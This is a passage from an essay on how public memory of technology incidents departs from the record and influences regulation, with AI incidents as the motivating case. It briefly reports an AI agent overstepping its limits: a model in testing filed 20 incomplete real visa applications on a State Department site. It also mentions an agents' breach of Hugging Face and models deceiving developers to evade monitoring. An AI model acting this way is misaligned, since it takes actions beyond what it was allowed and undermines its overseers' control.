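# How distorted public memory of technology incidents shapes later AI regulation

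## The claim: from incident to memory to law

Legislatures often regulate a dangerous technology after an accident has made the danger visible. In the months or years before the law passes, witnesses and reporters retell what happened, followed by campaigners, companies and politicians. Investigators also assemble logs, testimony and test results, but often more slowly. One view, with roots in the study of disasters, financial crises and collective memory, is that the retellings influence lawmakers more than the investigators' findings do, and that this makes the rules worse.

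In October 2026 a White House task force said that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and within days three US agencies published guidance on preparing for such incidents. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that policymakers need a shared way of describing what goes wrong before they can decide what to do about it. Without one, they may base their decisions on whichever account of an incident people remember by then.

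### Incidents, records and memories

An incident is an event in which a technology caused harm or broke a limit someone had set for it. Official definitions for AI differ on whether harm is necessary. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves the word for actual harm and calls potential dangers "AI hazards". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Union's AI Act also looks mainly to harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe, even when nobody has yet been harmed.

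A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Other high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. An event that falls outside every definition may leave no official record for people to check their version against when they retell it later.

The record is the documented facts about an incident, including logs, testimony and investigators' findings. It can be incomplete or wrong, because systems fail to log things and investigators make mistakes. But people can check it in ways they can't check recollection.

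Collective memory is the version of a past event that a group shares and passes on, and public memory is the version that a whole public holds. Scholars usually trace the modern idea to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs, who published a book on the social frameworks of memory in 1925. They still disagree about where collective memory resides. Hirst and colleagues, quoted in the terminology database Loterre, distinguish definitions based on public symbols that a society maintains from those based on individual memories that its members share. A legislator may draw on either kind, by citing a famous film or a personal recollection. Wertsch (2012), in *Texts of Memory and Texts of History*, contrasts collective memory with formal history and starts from the assumption that people are "cognitive misers", who economise on mental effort.

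Public memory can therefore be expected to shorten the record. It is distorted only when it departs from the record in a way that would change a judgement about cause, scale or remedy. Suppose a cable car stops for nine hours with forty people aboard because a contractor fitted a worn brake sensor and the operator ignored two warnings about it. A year later, one resident says that "it got stuck because nobody dealt with a bad sensor". This leaves out the hours, the passengers and the contractor, but the resident would still want better maintenance. Another resident says that "the computer trapped them", which misstates the cause, and would want to get rid of the computer.

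In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) used an experiment to separate the effects of shortening a text from those of retelling it. They had online workers shorten 16 medical abstracts, each about 2,000 characters long, in chains. The first worker cut the abstract to 1,000 characters, the next cut that summary to 500, and so on through 250 and 125 to 64. Other workers summarised the original abstract directly to each length. Both groups had to leave things out, so any extra error in the chains came from retelling. Graders then judged whether each summary fully captured a given fact, kept its essence, lost it or contradicted it.

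Retelling did the most damage to an abstract's conclusion, its most important part. At a given length, the chains represented the conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the direct summaries did. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers adjusted for smoking. The last summary in one chain contradicted that finding. Key phrases that had survived several steps became more likely to survive the next one, while facts became less likely to, which suggests that people can keep repeating the words used to describe an event after the meaning has been lost. The workers had the text in front of them and no stake in the outcome, so the experiment isolates careless retelling and does not test partisan retelling or memory over years.

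### Regulators, investigators, courts and AI agents

Legislatures pass statutes, and regulators are agencies that write and enforce detailed rules under them. Courts decide who must pay compensation or suffer punishment. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) includes the case of Air Canada, which had to compensate a passenger over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. An investigation body has the narrower job of establishing the causes of an incident, and it is separate from those who regulate or punish. The separation matters because, as Hoefer notes, a report on what engineers knew, and when, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent a recurrence.

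In AI, the company that built or deployed the system often holds the logs and writes the first account of an incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act gives it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Responsibilities after an incident are still partly unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards agency, lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

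Many of the newest incidents involve AI agents, which are systems that take in information from their surroundings and act on their own towards a goal that someone has given them. An agent usually consists of a generative model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and software that gives the model tools. This description follows the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, they do not treat the action as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer gives an example in which a model crossed a limit without anyone hacking anything. The model, which the AI company Anthropic was testing, could not load a practice copy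 of a government form. It found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. The department processed none of them.

### The argument in five premises

The claim about memory and law is a chain of five premises:

1. The public comes to remember incidents in a form that departs from the record.
2. Lawmakers act on the remembered form.
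3. The resulting rules fit the incident's causes worse than rules drawn from the record would.
4. AI incidents are subject to the same process.
5. Early documentation and independent investigation can reduce the distortion.

Evidence for the first premise has to show that many people share the same error about an incident's cause, scale or remedy, not just that they forget details. The best evidence would compare an investigators' report with later news coverage, surveys and speeches. Experiments on retelling supply a mechanism for such errors. In work described by Penn Today, Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim analysed data from 11,000 participants and found that as news travels from its source, people select facts, add interpretations and lean towards the negative. Short public accounts that kept the cause right would count against the premise, as would errors that varied without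 ever forming a common story.

It is harder to establish whether lawmakers act on the remembered form of an incident, because they may act before the facts are known. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that major US financial laws invariably follow crises and that Congress passes them when information about what happened is scarce. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) attributes the haste to a wish to limit economic harm and calm the public. But acting without information is different from acting on a distorted memory. Romano's later paper, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, links heavier media attention before crisis laws to larger regulatory effects. This is evidence about how much lawmakers regulate, but it doesn't show what they thought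 had caused the crisis.

Hearings and bill texts that repeat an error after investigators have corrected it would be better evidence. This could happen through an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people voice it. The premise that distorted memory shapes law would be weaker if laws followed investigators' recommendations, or if their main provisions came from drafts written before the incident. In the second case, the incident would have prompted the law, but memory of it would not have determined the content.

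The third premise depends on comparing the law that passed with the law that the same legislature would have written from the record. Nobody can observe the second law, but investigators' recommendations can stand in for it. If a statute imposes duties that would not have prevented the incident, and omits measures that investigators thought would have, it looks like a mismatched remedy, written for the remembered cause rather than the documented one. Romano similarly argues that crisis laws adopt off-the-rack solutions that often suit the problem poorly, and that American checks and balances then make them hard to repeal. She therefore recommends sunset provisions, which force lawmakers to revisit a statute after a set time.

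*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes that picture with a study of seven major US laws passed between 1913 and 2020. Crises, close elections and a bank merger all prompted major legislation, and proposals rarely got through Congress without substantial changes. This weakens the case that such laws are hasty and ready-made, but a bill can go through long bargaining and still address the wrong cause. Financial crises are also an imperfect guide to technology incidents, which more often have a physical or technical cause that investigators can isolate.

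AI will follow the same course only if retellings of AI incidents depart from the logs in ways that change what people want done, and lawmakers pick up those versions. An obvious case to examine is the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Some researchers already assume that the media distort AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) urges policymakers to develop automated tools that flag overrepresented cases, such as viral incidents of low severity. But AI may differ from older technologies because agents can leave detailed logs, and developers sometimes publish their own accounts before anyone else knows of the event. If retellings preserved the causes given in those accounts, the parallel with older technologies would weaken. The incidents of 2026 are also months old at most, so evidence about them can show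 early retelling but not yet a settled memory.

The fifth premise, about prevention, would gain support if incidents with a prompt, independent account kept their documented causes in later public versions more often than comparable incidents without one. The retelling experiment offers some encouragement. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at summaries that descended from the best version at the previous step, most kinds of fact survived at least as well as in direct summaries of the original. The conclusion was an exception. Since the conclusion about an incident is usually its cause, the cause may still be garbled even if an investigator states it well and early.

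An investigation also depends on the evidence available. For incidents with AI agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the system used. What people preserve can then influence what others remember. A passage in the Society of American Archivists' entry on *collective memory* says that archives shape perceptions of which stories are valuable and accessible. Archives are also selective, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that dramatic, novel, English-language cases are more likely to enter public databases. Judge and Awrey (2024) propose a standing cycle of commissions to review financial regulation every ten years, but they expect only a modest improvement in the quality and legitimacy of the rules. It would count against the premise if a public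 story stayed the same after a thorough report, or if reports regularly arrived after the vote.

### Two rival views

On one rival view, the chain from incident to memory to law matters little because most disasters don't change the law. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries using the scores, from 1 to 5, that governments gave themselves on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. Countries with unusually frequent or severe floods, storms and other hazards in 2007–2011 did not improve more in 2011–2015, as they should have if disasters drove reform. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether exposure was measured by events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. The finding applies only partly to technology, because the scores are self-reported and concern natural hazards,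 for which there is often no company to blame and no product to ban.

Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) write in *Recalibrating risk* that the common claim that crises spur regulation remains, in a phrase they quote, "virtually unexamined". They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change, while the Acid Rain Program of 1990 needed no crisis. Their volume, *Policy Shock*, cannot show how often disasters lead to law, because they chose cases in which some change typically followed. Even in those cases, the responses ranged from tighter standards to cosmetic measures that masked inaction. If this view is right, distorted memory could still shape the few laws that do pass, but it would explain little about regulation as a whole.

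Scholars who hold the other rival view agree that memory moves lawmakers, but think this is mostly good. John Coffee argues in *The political economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that legislators can overcome the financial industry's resistance to comprehensive reform only after a catastrophic market collapse. Public outrage then achieves what argument could not in quieter times. Coffee concedes that the resulting laws show traces of a desire for retribution. But these scholars worry more about forgetting. As *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* summarises their view, memories of a crisis fade, Congress turns to other things, and firms press agencies to soften the rules. Romano, by contrast, fears that bad crisis laws will stay on the books. Both fears can be justified if a statute survives while its enforcement weakens.

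Coffee's argument is strongest against the third premise, which compares a law made from memory with a law made from the record. Where an industry can block reform in ordinary times, the realistic alternative to a crude law may be no law, so a poorly fitting rule could still be an improvement. But the argument does not show that the story has to be false. In the episodes Coffee cites, investigators had uncovered abundant evidence of fraud, and the public was angry about things that had happened. A short, vivid account can persuade a legislature to act and still get the cause right. The case for distortion in particular therefore needs incidents where an accurate short account would not have been enough to pass the law but an inaccurate one was.

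## How public memory changes an event, or loses it

Halbwachs gave a reason to expect that the public will remember incidents differently from the record. He held that people remember as members of groups, such as a family, a class or a congregation, and that each group rebuilds its past to meet its present needs. His chapter *Historical Memory and Collective Memory* distinguishes memories organised around one person, who sees them from a single point of view, from memories spread across a group whose members each hold a partial image. On this view, nobody remembers the whole of a public event, and what the group remembers depends on who talks about the event, who listens and what they need it for.

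The sociologist Barry Schwartz studied the art in the US Capitol and found that the meaning of historical events changed massively from before the Civil War to after it. But according to *Collective memory: between individual systems of consciousness and social systems*, his work also counts against Halbwachs's stronger claim, that every generation can remake the past from scratch, because recorded history can be used selectively but not rebuilt at will. *Distortions of Collective Memory* similarly argues that groups delete, shade and exaggerate facts but rarely fabricate an event outright. One exception it gives is a story that a woman's descendants invented in 1876 to create a tourist attraction in Philadelphia. If this is right, a distorted memory of a technology incident will usually be based on a real incident, and the errors will be in what people have left out, exaggerated or moved.

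The American sociologist Michael Schudson (1997), in *Dynamics of distortion in collective memory*, sorted the ways this happens into four. He called them distanciation, instrumentalization, narrativization and conventionalization. In plainer words:

- Distance: as time passes, people lose detail about an event and feel less strongly about it.
- Present use: people select and reshape parts of the past because doing so serves an interest they have now.
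- Narrative form: to pass the past on, people turn it into a story with a beginning, a turning point and an end, and they drop whatever doesn't fit the plot.
- Convention: people remember what they have the means to know, such as the records and pictures that survive, and they fit it into forms that are already familiar.

None of the four requires anyone to lie. Misztal, a sociologist of memory, quotes Schudson's remark that memories people turn into stories are "prepared, planned and rehearsed socially and individually", and a well-rehearsed speaker may believe every word. The four also overlap, so a single error can have several sources. They are most useful as a checklist for a particular case, and one American fire illustrates all four.

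### The Cuyahoga River fire of June 1969

Shortly before noon on 22 June 1969, oil and debris floating on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland, Ohio, caught fire beneath two railway bridges. *Fables of the Cuyahoga* (Adler, 2002) reconstructs the event from local newspapers, letters and testimony. By some accounts the flames rose five storeys, but the fire was under control within thirty minutes. It caused about $50,000 in damage, most of it to one bridge. The *Cleveland Plain Dealer* ran a five-paragraph story on an inside page, and the *Cleveland Press* printed a small photograph of railway tracks with a caption. No photographer or television crew arrived in time to record the flames.

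Many Americans nevertheless remember seeing them. Carol Browner, a former head of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recalled a photograph of "flames, fire, shooting right out of the water in downtown Cleveland". Adler thinks Browner most likely had in mind a picture that *Time* magazine printed on 1 August 1969. It shows a fireboat on the burning Cuyahoga, but during a different fire, in November 1952. The 1952 fire ruined a shipyard and caused losses of $500,000 to $1.5 million, ten to thirty times the damage of 1969. Nobody died, because it started on a Saturday afternoon when few shipyard employees were at work.

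The passage of time explains some of what people now get wrong. Adler lists ten earlier fires on the river, from 1868 to 1952, and nearly all of them are missing from the national story. One killed five men in 1912, and another burned for five days in 1936. Later writers also muddled dates and durations. One environmental history has the river burning for eight days in 1969, and another book puts the eight days in 1959. But the largest errors about the scale of the fire were in national print almost from the start. *Time* printed the photograph less than six weeks after the fire, and the same article reported that the two bridges "were nearly destroyed", when in fact the heat had warped the ties on one of them.

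Convention is a likelier explanation for the photograph. A story about a burning river calls for a picture of one, and the only striking picture available was seventeen years old. Readers had no reason to doubt it, because it matched what they expected such a fire to look like. Convention may also help explain why Cleveland became the symbol when other rivers had also burned. Fires broke out on a river leading into Baltimore harbour in 1926, on the Buffalo River in the 1960s and repeatedly on the Rouge River in Michigan. Adler suggests that the 1969 fire came when Americans had become alarmed about the environment and were looking for symbols of the crisis. At the time of the earlier fires, people judged a river mainly by whether ships could use it.

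People began using the Cuyahoga fire in political arguments within two days. Cleveland's mayor, Carl Stokes, wrote to the governor of Ohio that the state was licensing polluters and doing nothing to prevent such fires. State officials replied that the city's own sewers were a major source of the oil, and threatened to take action against the city. Decades later, federal officials and campaigners were citing the fire as proof of the country's environmental progress. Mary Gade admitted in 1996 that virtually every Earth Day speaker, herself included, pointed out "with numbing predictability" that the Cuyahoga no longer burned.

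The fire's place in history changed mainly because people fitted it into a story. In the usual telling, Cleveland neglects its river, the river catches fire, Congress passes the Clean Water Act of 1972 and the water recovers. Some careful versions mention other events, as when Justice John Paul Stevens of the Supreme Court wrote in a 2001 dissent that Congress had responded "to that dramatic event, and to others like it". Shorter versions leave out the other events. They also leave out the cleanup that began before the fire, because with it included the fire could not be the turning point. In November 1968, seven months before the fire, Cleveland's voters approved by two to one a $100 million bond issue to clean up and protect the river. The city spent about $30 million on waste treatment works between 1967 and 1970. By Stokes's account, the state contributed less than $1 million in that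 period and the federal government nothing.

Opinion polls from the late 1960s also show concern about water pollution rising sharply, and an oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, had drawn national attention to it. The fire therefore gave an existing movement a memorable image. The errors in the public memory of the fire don't show how much it added to the votes for the Act.

Much of what people remember is true. The river did burn, and it was filthy. A federal report of October 1968 put it among the most polluted in the country, and federal officials found no visible life in its lower stretch. The chairman of Ohio's Water Pollution Control Board told a reporter a few days after the fire that he knew of no case in which the board had fined a polluter or revoked a permit. Adler writes that Cleveland could also have done more to stop oil and debris from building up, and that better sewage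 treatment alone would have done little to reduce the risk of fire. He accepts that federal intervention probably sped up the cleanup of rivers in many parts of the country.

The remaining errors distort the event, but not all in the same direction. The borrowed photograph makes the 1969 fire look much bigger than it was, while forgetting the ten earlier fires makes the river look less dangerous than it was. Leaving out the bond issue and the state permits has the most effect on which remedy people choose. The permits protected factories on the river from public nuisance suits, so the city could do little about what they discharged. Someone who knows this might want to change the permits before turning to federal control, which will seem like the only option to anyone who believes that Cleveland simply didn't care.

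Adler also has a present-day use for the fire. In a later essay, *The Fable of Federal Environmental Regulation* (2004), he argues that environmental protection could improve if state and local governments made more of the decisions. This purpose doesn't make his figures wrong, and readers can check them against the newspapers of the time, but it may affect which facts he emphasises.

### Experiments on retelling

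The Cuyahoga shows how badly a public can misremember an event, but nobody measured the changes as they happened. Decades earlier, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had devised a way to do that, called serial reproduction, which he described in *Remembering* (1932). Each person in a chain reproduced the previous person's version of a story or drawing from memory. When Bartlett's British participants passed on a Native American ghost story, it grew shorter, lost its unfamiliar details and came to resemble stories they already knew. In one chain of drawings, a stylised Egyptian owl turned into a cat. Bartlett called this conventionalisation, and it is close to the fourth item on Schudson's list. However, he mostly reported examples, so his work is better evidence that such changes can happen than of how often they do.

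*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) later applied the method to information about risk, using chains of ten people to pass on information about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical with disputed effects. The content of the messages gradually disappeared, while the sense of risk grew. Moussaïd and colleagues explain that participants reshaped what they heard to fit what they already believed about the danger, and so influenced the next person's judgement. In a computer simulation of this mechanism, small initial biases tended to become more extreme, even when the message that started the chain contradicted them.

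They also found that messages in different chains became less alike as they travelled. This complicates the first premise, which requires many people to share the same error, because retelling alone seems to produce many different errors. In the Cuyahoga case, the shared error came from a national magazine, which gave millions of people the same wrong picture at the same time. Retelling may therefore explain why the public's sense of danger grows, while mass media do more to determine which wrong version people share.

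*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a follow-up with the same articles on triclosan, found that stress made people amplify the risk less when they passed information on. Participants spent three minutes on each of six articles, from sources that included Wikipedia, Greenpeace, the German Environment Agency and a cosmetics trade association. They then had 17 minutes to write a message informing another participant about the chemical. Stress in a laboratory isn't the same as fear of the hazard itself, so the result is weak evidence about people living beside a damaged reactor, but it does count against a simple link between agitation and exaggeration.

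Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, compared how people pass on information about a more dreaded hazard and a less dreaded one. Psychologists call a danger a "dread risk" when people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic, as with nuclear accidents. The study placed 154 people in 14 chains, seven about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, which worried the participants less. The first person in each chain read four articles, about 1,500 words in total, that balanced dangers against advantages, then wrote a message for the second person. Each person wrote a message for the next, up to the eighth. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth position. In one branch, the sixth person read only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also read the original articles.

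The data support the claim that people wrote more negatively about the topic they dreaded more, but they don't establish that dread speeds up the drift towards bad news. Across all positions, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. The negative share rose along the nuclear chains, while Jagiello and Hills found no significant change along the food chains. When they tested directly whether position in the chain mattered more for one topic than for the other, they found no significant difference, though with seven chains for each topic they could easily have missed one. Participants' own estimates of the risk also rose, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and rose as much for food additives as for nuclear energy.

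The fork in the chains bears on whether a balanced report can correct a distorted story. Participants in the sixth position who read the original articles distorted a statement with a probability of 20%, against 61% for those who did not. They also added more new statements. In the nuclear chains, though, their messages were still more negative than those at the start, and Jagiello and Hills could not statistically distinguish them from messages on the other branch. Each group in that comparison had only seven members, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Even so, a full and balanced account corrected the facts much more clearly than the tone. Prior knowledge helped more. Participants who already knew something about the subject passed on less negative messages and changed their own opinions less.

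### How attention fades and returns

In *The universal decay of collective memory and attention* (2019), Cristian Candia and colleagues studied how long public attention lasts, using citations of scientific papers and patents and online attention to songs, films and biographies. They distinguish communicative memory, which is what people tell one another, from cultural memory, which is what people write down or record. Attention in communicative memory fades quickly, but some of it moves into cultural memory, where it fades slowly.

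Suppose that an event starts with an amount of attention N, all of it in conversation. Let p be the rate at which people stop talking about it, r the rate at which talk turns into records, and q the rate at which people stop consulting the records. The attention in conversation then falls at the rate p + r. The attention in records grows from the talk that people write down and shrinks at the rate q. Adding the two stores gives the total attention S after time t:

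S(t) = N / (p + r − q) × [(p − q) e^(−(p + r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

In an invented example with N = 100, p = 0.9, r = 0.1 and q = 0.05, and time in years, total attention after one year is about 43, of which 37 is conversation and 6 is records. It falls to about 8.8 after five years, nearly all of it in records, and to about 3.9 after twenty. The event loses more than nine-tenths of its attention in the first five years, then only a little over half of the remainder in the next fifteen.

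The equation models how much attention an event gets, not whether people remember it correctly. But it suggests why an error in the records matters more than an error in conversation. In the example, anyone who thinks about the event after twenty years almost certainly learned of it from a document, a film or a photograph. An error that spread only in conversation would have disappeared by then, while the picture in *Time* could keep misleading readers for decades. Candia and colleagues fitted their model to cultural products, not disasters, so the rates for an industrial accident could be quite different.

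In this model attention can only fall, but a new disaster can revive interest in an old one. *The memory remains* (Ruth García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied this using page views of Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes. When an aircraft crashed, readers also turned to articles about earlier crashes. The effect depended on how similar the two crashes were, how close they were in time and place, and how Wikipedia's links connected the articles. On average, the extra views of the old crashes together exceeded the views of the new one. Page views don't measure what readers learned, but they suggest that people read about old accidents just when a new one has made them look for a pattern, and any error in the old account will then reach many readers.

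New events can also draw attention away from others. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, 2025) examined twenty years of American news about risk and identified 14 events that stood out from the general coverage. Two of them, the "War on Terror" and COVID-19, reduced coverage of other risks. An incident that happens in such a period may never receive much public attention.

### Forgotten disasters

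Forgetting can also distort public memory. People who have forgotten a kind of harm will think it rarer or milder than it is, and they are unlikely to ask for protection from it. A heat wave killed more than 700 people in Chicago in 1995, but *The Long Shadow of Disaster* (Kofman Bos, Ullberg and 't Hart, 2005) says it has been "practically erased" from American public memory. Americans remember Hurricane Andrew and the Lockerbie airliner bombing much more vividly, though both killed far fewer people. This may be partly because a heat wave leaves little wreckage to photograph and has no obvious culprit.

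Kofman Bos and colleagues argue that what the public remembers of a disaster depends on a political contest between the people it harmed and the officials who handled it. The number of deaths evidently does not determine what is remembered. Their study compared two European cases from the 1990s, using government documents, press coverage and interviews.

In October 1992 an Israeli cargo plane crashed into two apartment buildings in the Bijlmermeer, a poor and largely immigrant district of Amsterdam, and killed 43 people. The press and official reports at first praised the city's response. Officials said the plane had been carrying flowers and perfume, but two weeks after the crash a resident found scraps of a cargo document that mentioned military equipment. A year later, a research centre announced that the plane had carried depleted uranium as a counterweight in its tail and that some of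 it was missing. Residents and rescue workers began to blame the crash for their illnesses. The residents had little money or political influence, the population turned over every few years, and the state gave no support to victims who wanted to organise. Reopening the case took years of persistence by a few individuals and the help of one member of parliament.

Parliament finally held an inquiry in 1999. Its committee concluded that the cargo had not been hazardous, but that other toxic substances released in the crash had probably made many people ill. Almost every Dutch medical specialist disagreed, and a health study completed in 2004 found no significant problems linked to exposure. The early memory of a well-managed accident left out that officials had not given full information about the uranium and the cargo, while the residents' memory of a poisoned neighbourhood went further than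 the medical evidence supported. By 2005 the local activists had fallen silent and the crash was fading from national memory.

The second disaster was the sinking of the ferry *Estonia* in the Baltic Sea in September 1994, which killed 852 people, 501 of them Swedes. Within a month, Swedish survivors and relatives had formed nearly twenty groups, nine of which became formal associations. Many members were middle-class and knew how to deal with a bureaucracy, and the government twice gave the associations money. They also had a grievance. The prime minister had declared that every effort should go into raising the ship, but the government later decided to leave the wreck on the seabed, with most of the dead still missing, and hired a contractor to cover it in concrete. Under pressure, it halted the work in 1996.

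The official investigators took more than three years to report on the *Estonia* and did not fully explain the sinking. They stressed the ship's construction, while experts working for the German shipyard that had built it blamed poor maintenance. Without a full explanation, rumours spread about weapons smuggling and the Russian mafia. In 2004 a retired customs officer revealed that ferries on the route had carried secret military electronics, but another government investigation found no connection with the sinking. These victims had kept the disaster in public view for a decade without producing an agreed account of its cause.

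Kofman Bos and colleagues conclude that victims with more resources and better organisation are more likely to keep a disaster on the political agenda. They warn that two cases are too few to generalise from. They picked both because victims and government had clashed, so neither case shows what happens when victims never make themselves heard. The *Estonia* killed about twenty times as many people as the other disaster, which could explain some of the difference. Their argument covers only sudden disasters. Victims of slower harm, such as the chemical pollution at Love Canal in New York State, first have to persuade others that a disaster is happening.

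Companies may try to make the public forget an event sooner. *On the Forgetting of Corporate Irresponsibility* (Mena, Rintamäki and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "forgetting work" for efforts to make others forget a firm's misconduct. People doing this work can first try to influence how the media report the event. Later they can silence those who keep bringing it up, and over a longer period they can remove or undermine reminders of it, such as documents, memorials and regularly retold stories.

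Mena and colleagues illustrate the idea with HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals. In 2003 its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, was accused of inflating profits by $1.4 billion, and many observers expected the company to fail. New managers removed every trace of Scrushy from the headquarters and the website, including his name on the conference centre, and closed the company museum. HealthSouth recovered, and its scandal is now largely forgotten, unlike Enron's. The example fits the theory, but it cannot show that removing Scrushy's name made people forget. The company also rebuilt its business, and reporters have less reason to recall an old scandal when a firm stops making bad news. Mena and colleagues did not measure how much forgetting any of these tactics causes.

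There is evidence that forgetting affects safety. Peter Madsen found that American coal mining firms remembered large disasters at other companies, which helped somewhat to prevent accidents at their own sites. They forgot smaller accidents much faster. They would presumably forget near misses even faster, although a near miss may have the same cause as the next disaster.

Images can also help people who want the public to remember an event. In *Depicting Disaster*, Woodfield (2025) compares mercury poisoning in Minamata, Japan, which doctors identified in 1956, with the dioxin leak at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. In both places companies and officials minimised the harm and obscured its cause. The poisons were invisible, so photographers, film-makers and local activists made pictures of the harm to people. These pictures showed what the official accounts had left out, whereas the Cleveland photograph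 had exaggerated a small fire. Whether an image distorts the public's memory depends on what it shows and on what people would have believed without it.

### From laboratory chains to decades

In both the experiments and the historical cases, people lose detail, keep the sense of danger and shift an account towards what they already think. The experiments are much weaker evidence of what happens to a public memory over thirty years.

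One reason is that strangers in a chain have no shared past. *Memory's Malleability* counts a shared memory as collective only if it helps to bind the group together. Americans tend to remember D-Day as the most important battle of the Second World War, while Russians name the battle of Leningrad, and each choice reflects how the nation sees itself. Someone who writes to an unknown participant about food additives has no such identity to protect. Laboratory experiments may therefore understate distortion, since people who care about an event have more reason to distort it. They may also overstate distortion, because rival groups who care about an event have a reason to catch each other's errors, as the mayor of Cleveland and the state of Ohio tried to do.

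Laboratory chains also leave out the companies, ministries and victims' associations that did much to shape the memory of the crash in Amsterdam and the sinking of the *Estonia*. The participants in Jagiello and Hills's study were in their early twenties on average, and none of them had to pass a story on to someone born after the event. Hirst, Yamashiro and Coman note in *Collective Memory from a Psychological Perspective* that psychologists have only recently begun to analyse collective memory. Some of that newer work compares generations, but a comparison of older and younger people at one moment can show only that they remember an event differently, not when their memories began to differ.

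The experiments also measured something narrower than the first premise requires. Jagiello and Hills counted positive and negative statements and asked people how risky a topic seemed, but did not ask what had caused a particular accident, who was to blame or what anyone should do about it. A growing sense of danger is an error about the size of a risk. Evidence that the public comes to share a false belief about a cause still has to come from cases like the Cuyahoga, which scholars usually choose because they already know that the public remembers them wrongly. These cases prove that such false beliefs do spread, but they don't show how often.

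Finally, people in a chain can return to the original only if the experimenter lets them. Outside the laboratory, anyone who thinks to check the record usually can. In 2002, the Sierra Club's website still presented the 1952 photograph as a picture of the 1969 fire. Adler wrote to the environmental group, and it corrected the caption.

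## Availability cascades: how repetition makes a risk seem larger

People who retell a story in separate chains end up with different versions of it, so retelling alone can't explain how millions of people come to share one mistaken belief about a danger. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, offers an explanation that combines a finding from psychology with a model from economics.

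The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. It saves effort and often works, but it goes wrong when examples come to mind for some reason other than how common they are, such as heavy news coverage. Collisions with deer killed about 100 Americans in 1996, but Kuran and Sunstein suggest that Americans fear waste dumps far more than deer because the news covers waste dumps so heavily. Sunstein (2002) adds in *Probability Neglect* that many people buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and that the number who keep it falls as their memories fade.

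In an availability cascade, people react to one another, so one person's alarm frightens a second, whose alarm frightens a third. If a million viewers see the same plane crash on television and each becomes afraid of flying, they have all used the availability heuristic, but this is not yet a cascade because each viewer is reacting to the crash and not to other people's fear.

### Learning from others and pleasing them

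In an informational cascade, people who know little about a question adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. In a reputational cascade, people say what others seem to want to hear, or keep quiet, to win approval or avoid blame. An availability cascade usually combines the two. Suppose two neighbours say a waste dump is making people ill. A third has doubts but agrees aloud, so as not to seem callous. A fourth, unaware that the third is pretending, hears three neighbours agree and becomes sincerely afraid.

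As more people voice the fear, everyone hears more examples of the danger, and the availability heuristic makes it seem more likely. People are also more inclined to believe a statement they have heard before, even if the same speaker keeps repeating it. Meanwhile, sceptics stop speaking, and reasons for calm become harder to recall. Kuran and Sunstein cite Solomon Asch's experiments to show how strong social pressure can be. Participants had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. When accomplices of the experimenter all gave the same wrong answer first, about a third of the participants' replies were wrong, though the right answer was obvious. Errors became much rarer when one accomplice disagreed with the others.

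Availability entrepreneurs are people or organisations that try to start or steer a cascade. They can work in government, business, the news media or a charity, and their motives can be selfish or altruistic. They try to change what people believe by publicising striking cases, comparing them with disasters people remember and placing the message in many outlets at once. For example, companies that want a legal limit on damages talk about the most extravagant awards. They also try to change what people dare to say by portraying agreement as virtuous and doubt as heartless. An official then risks more by questioning a claim about poisoned children than by repeating it, even if the official privately thinks the claim is weak.

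### Why the third person ignores their own evidence

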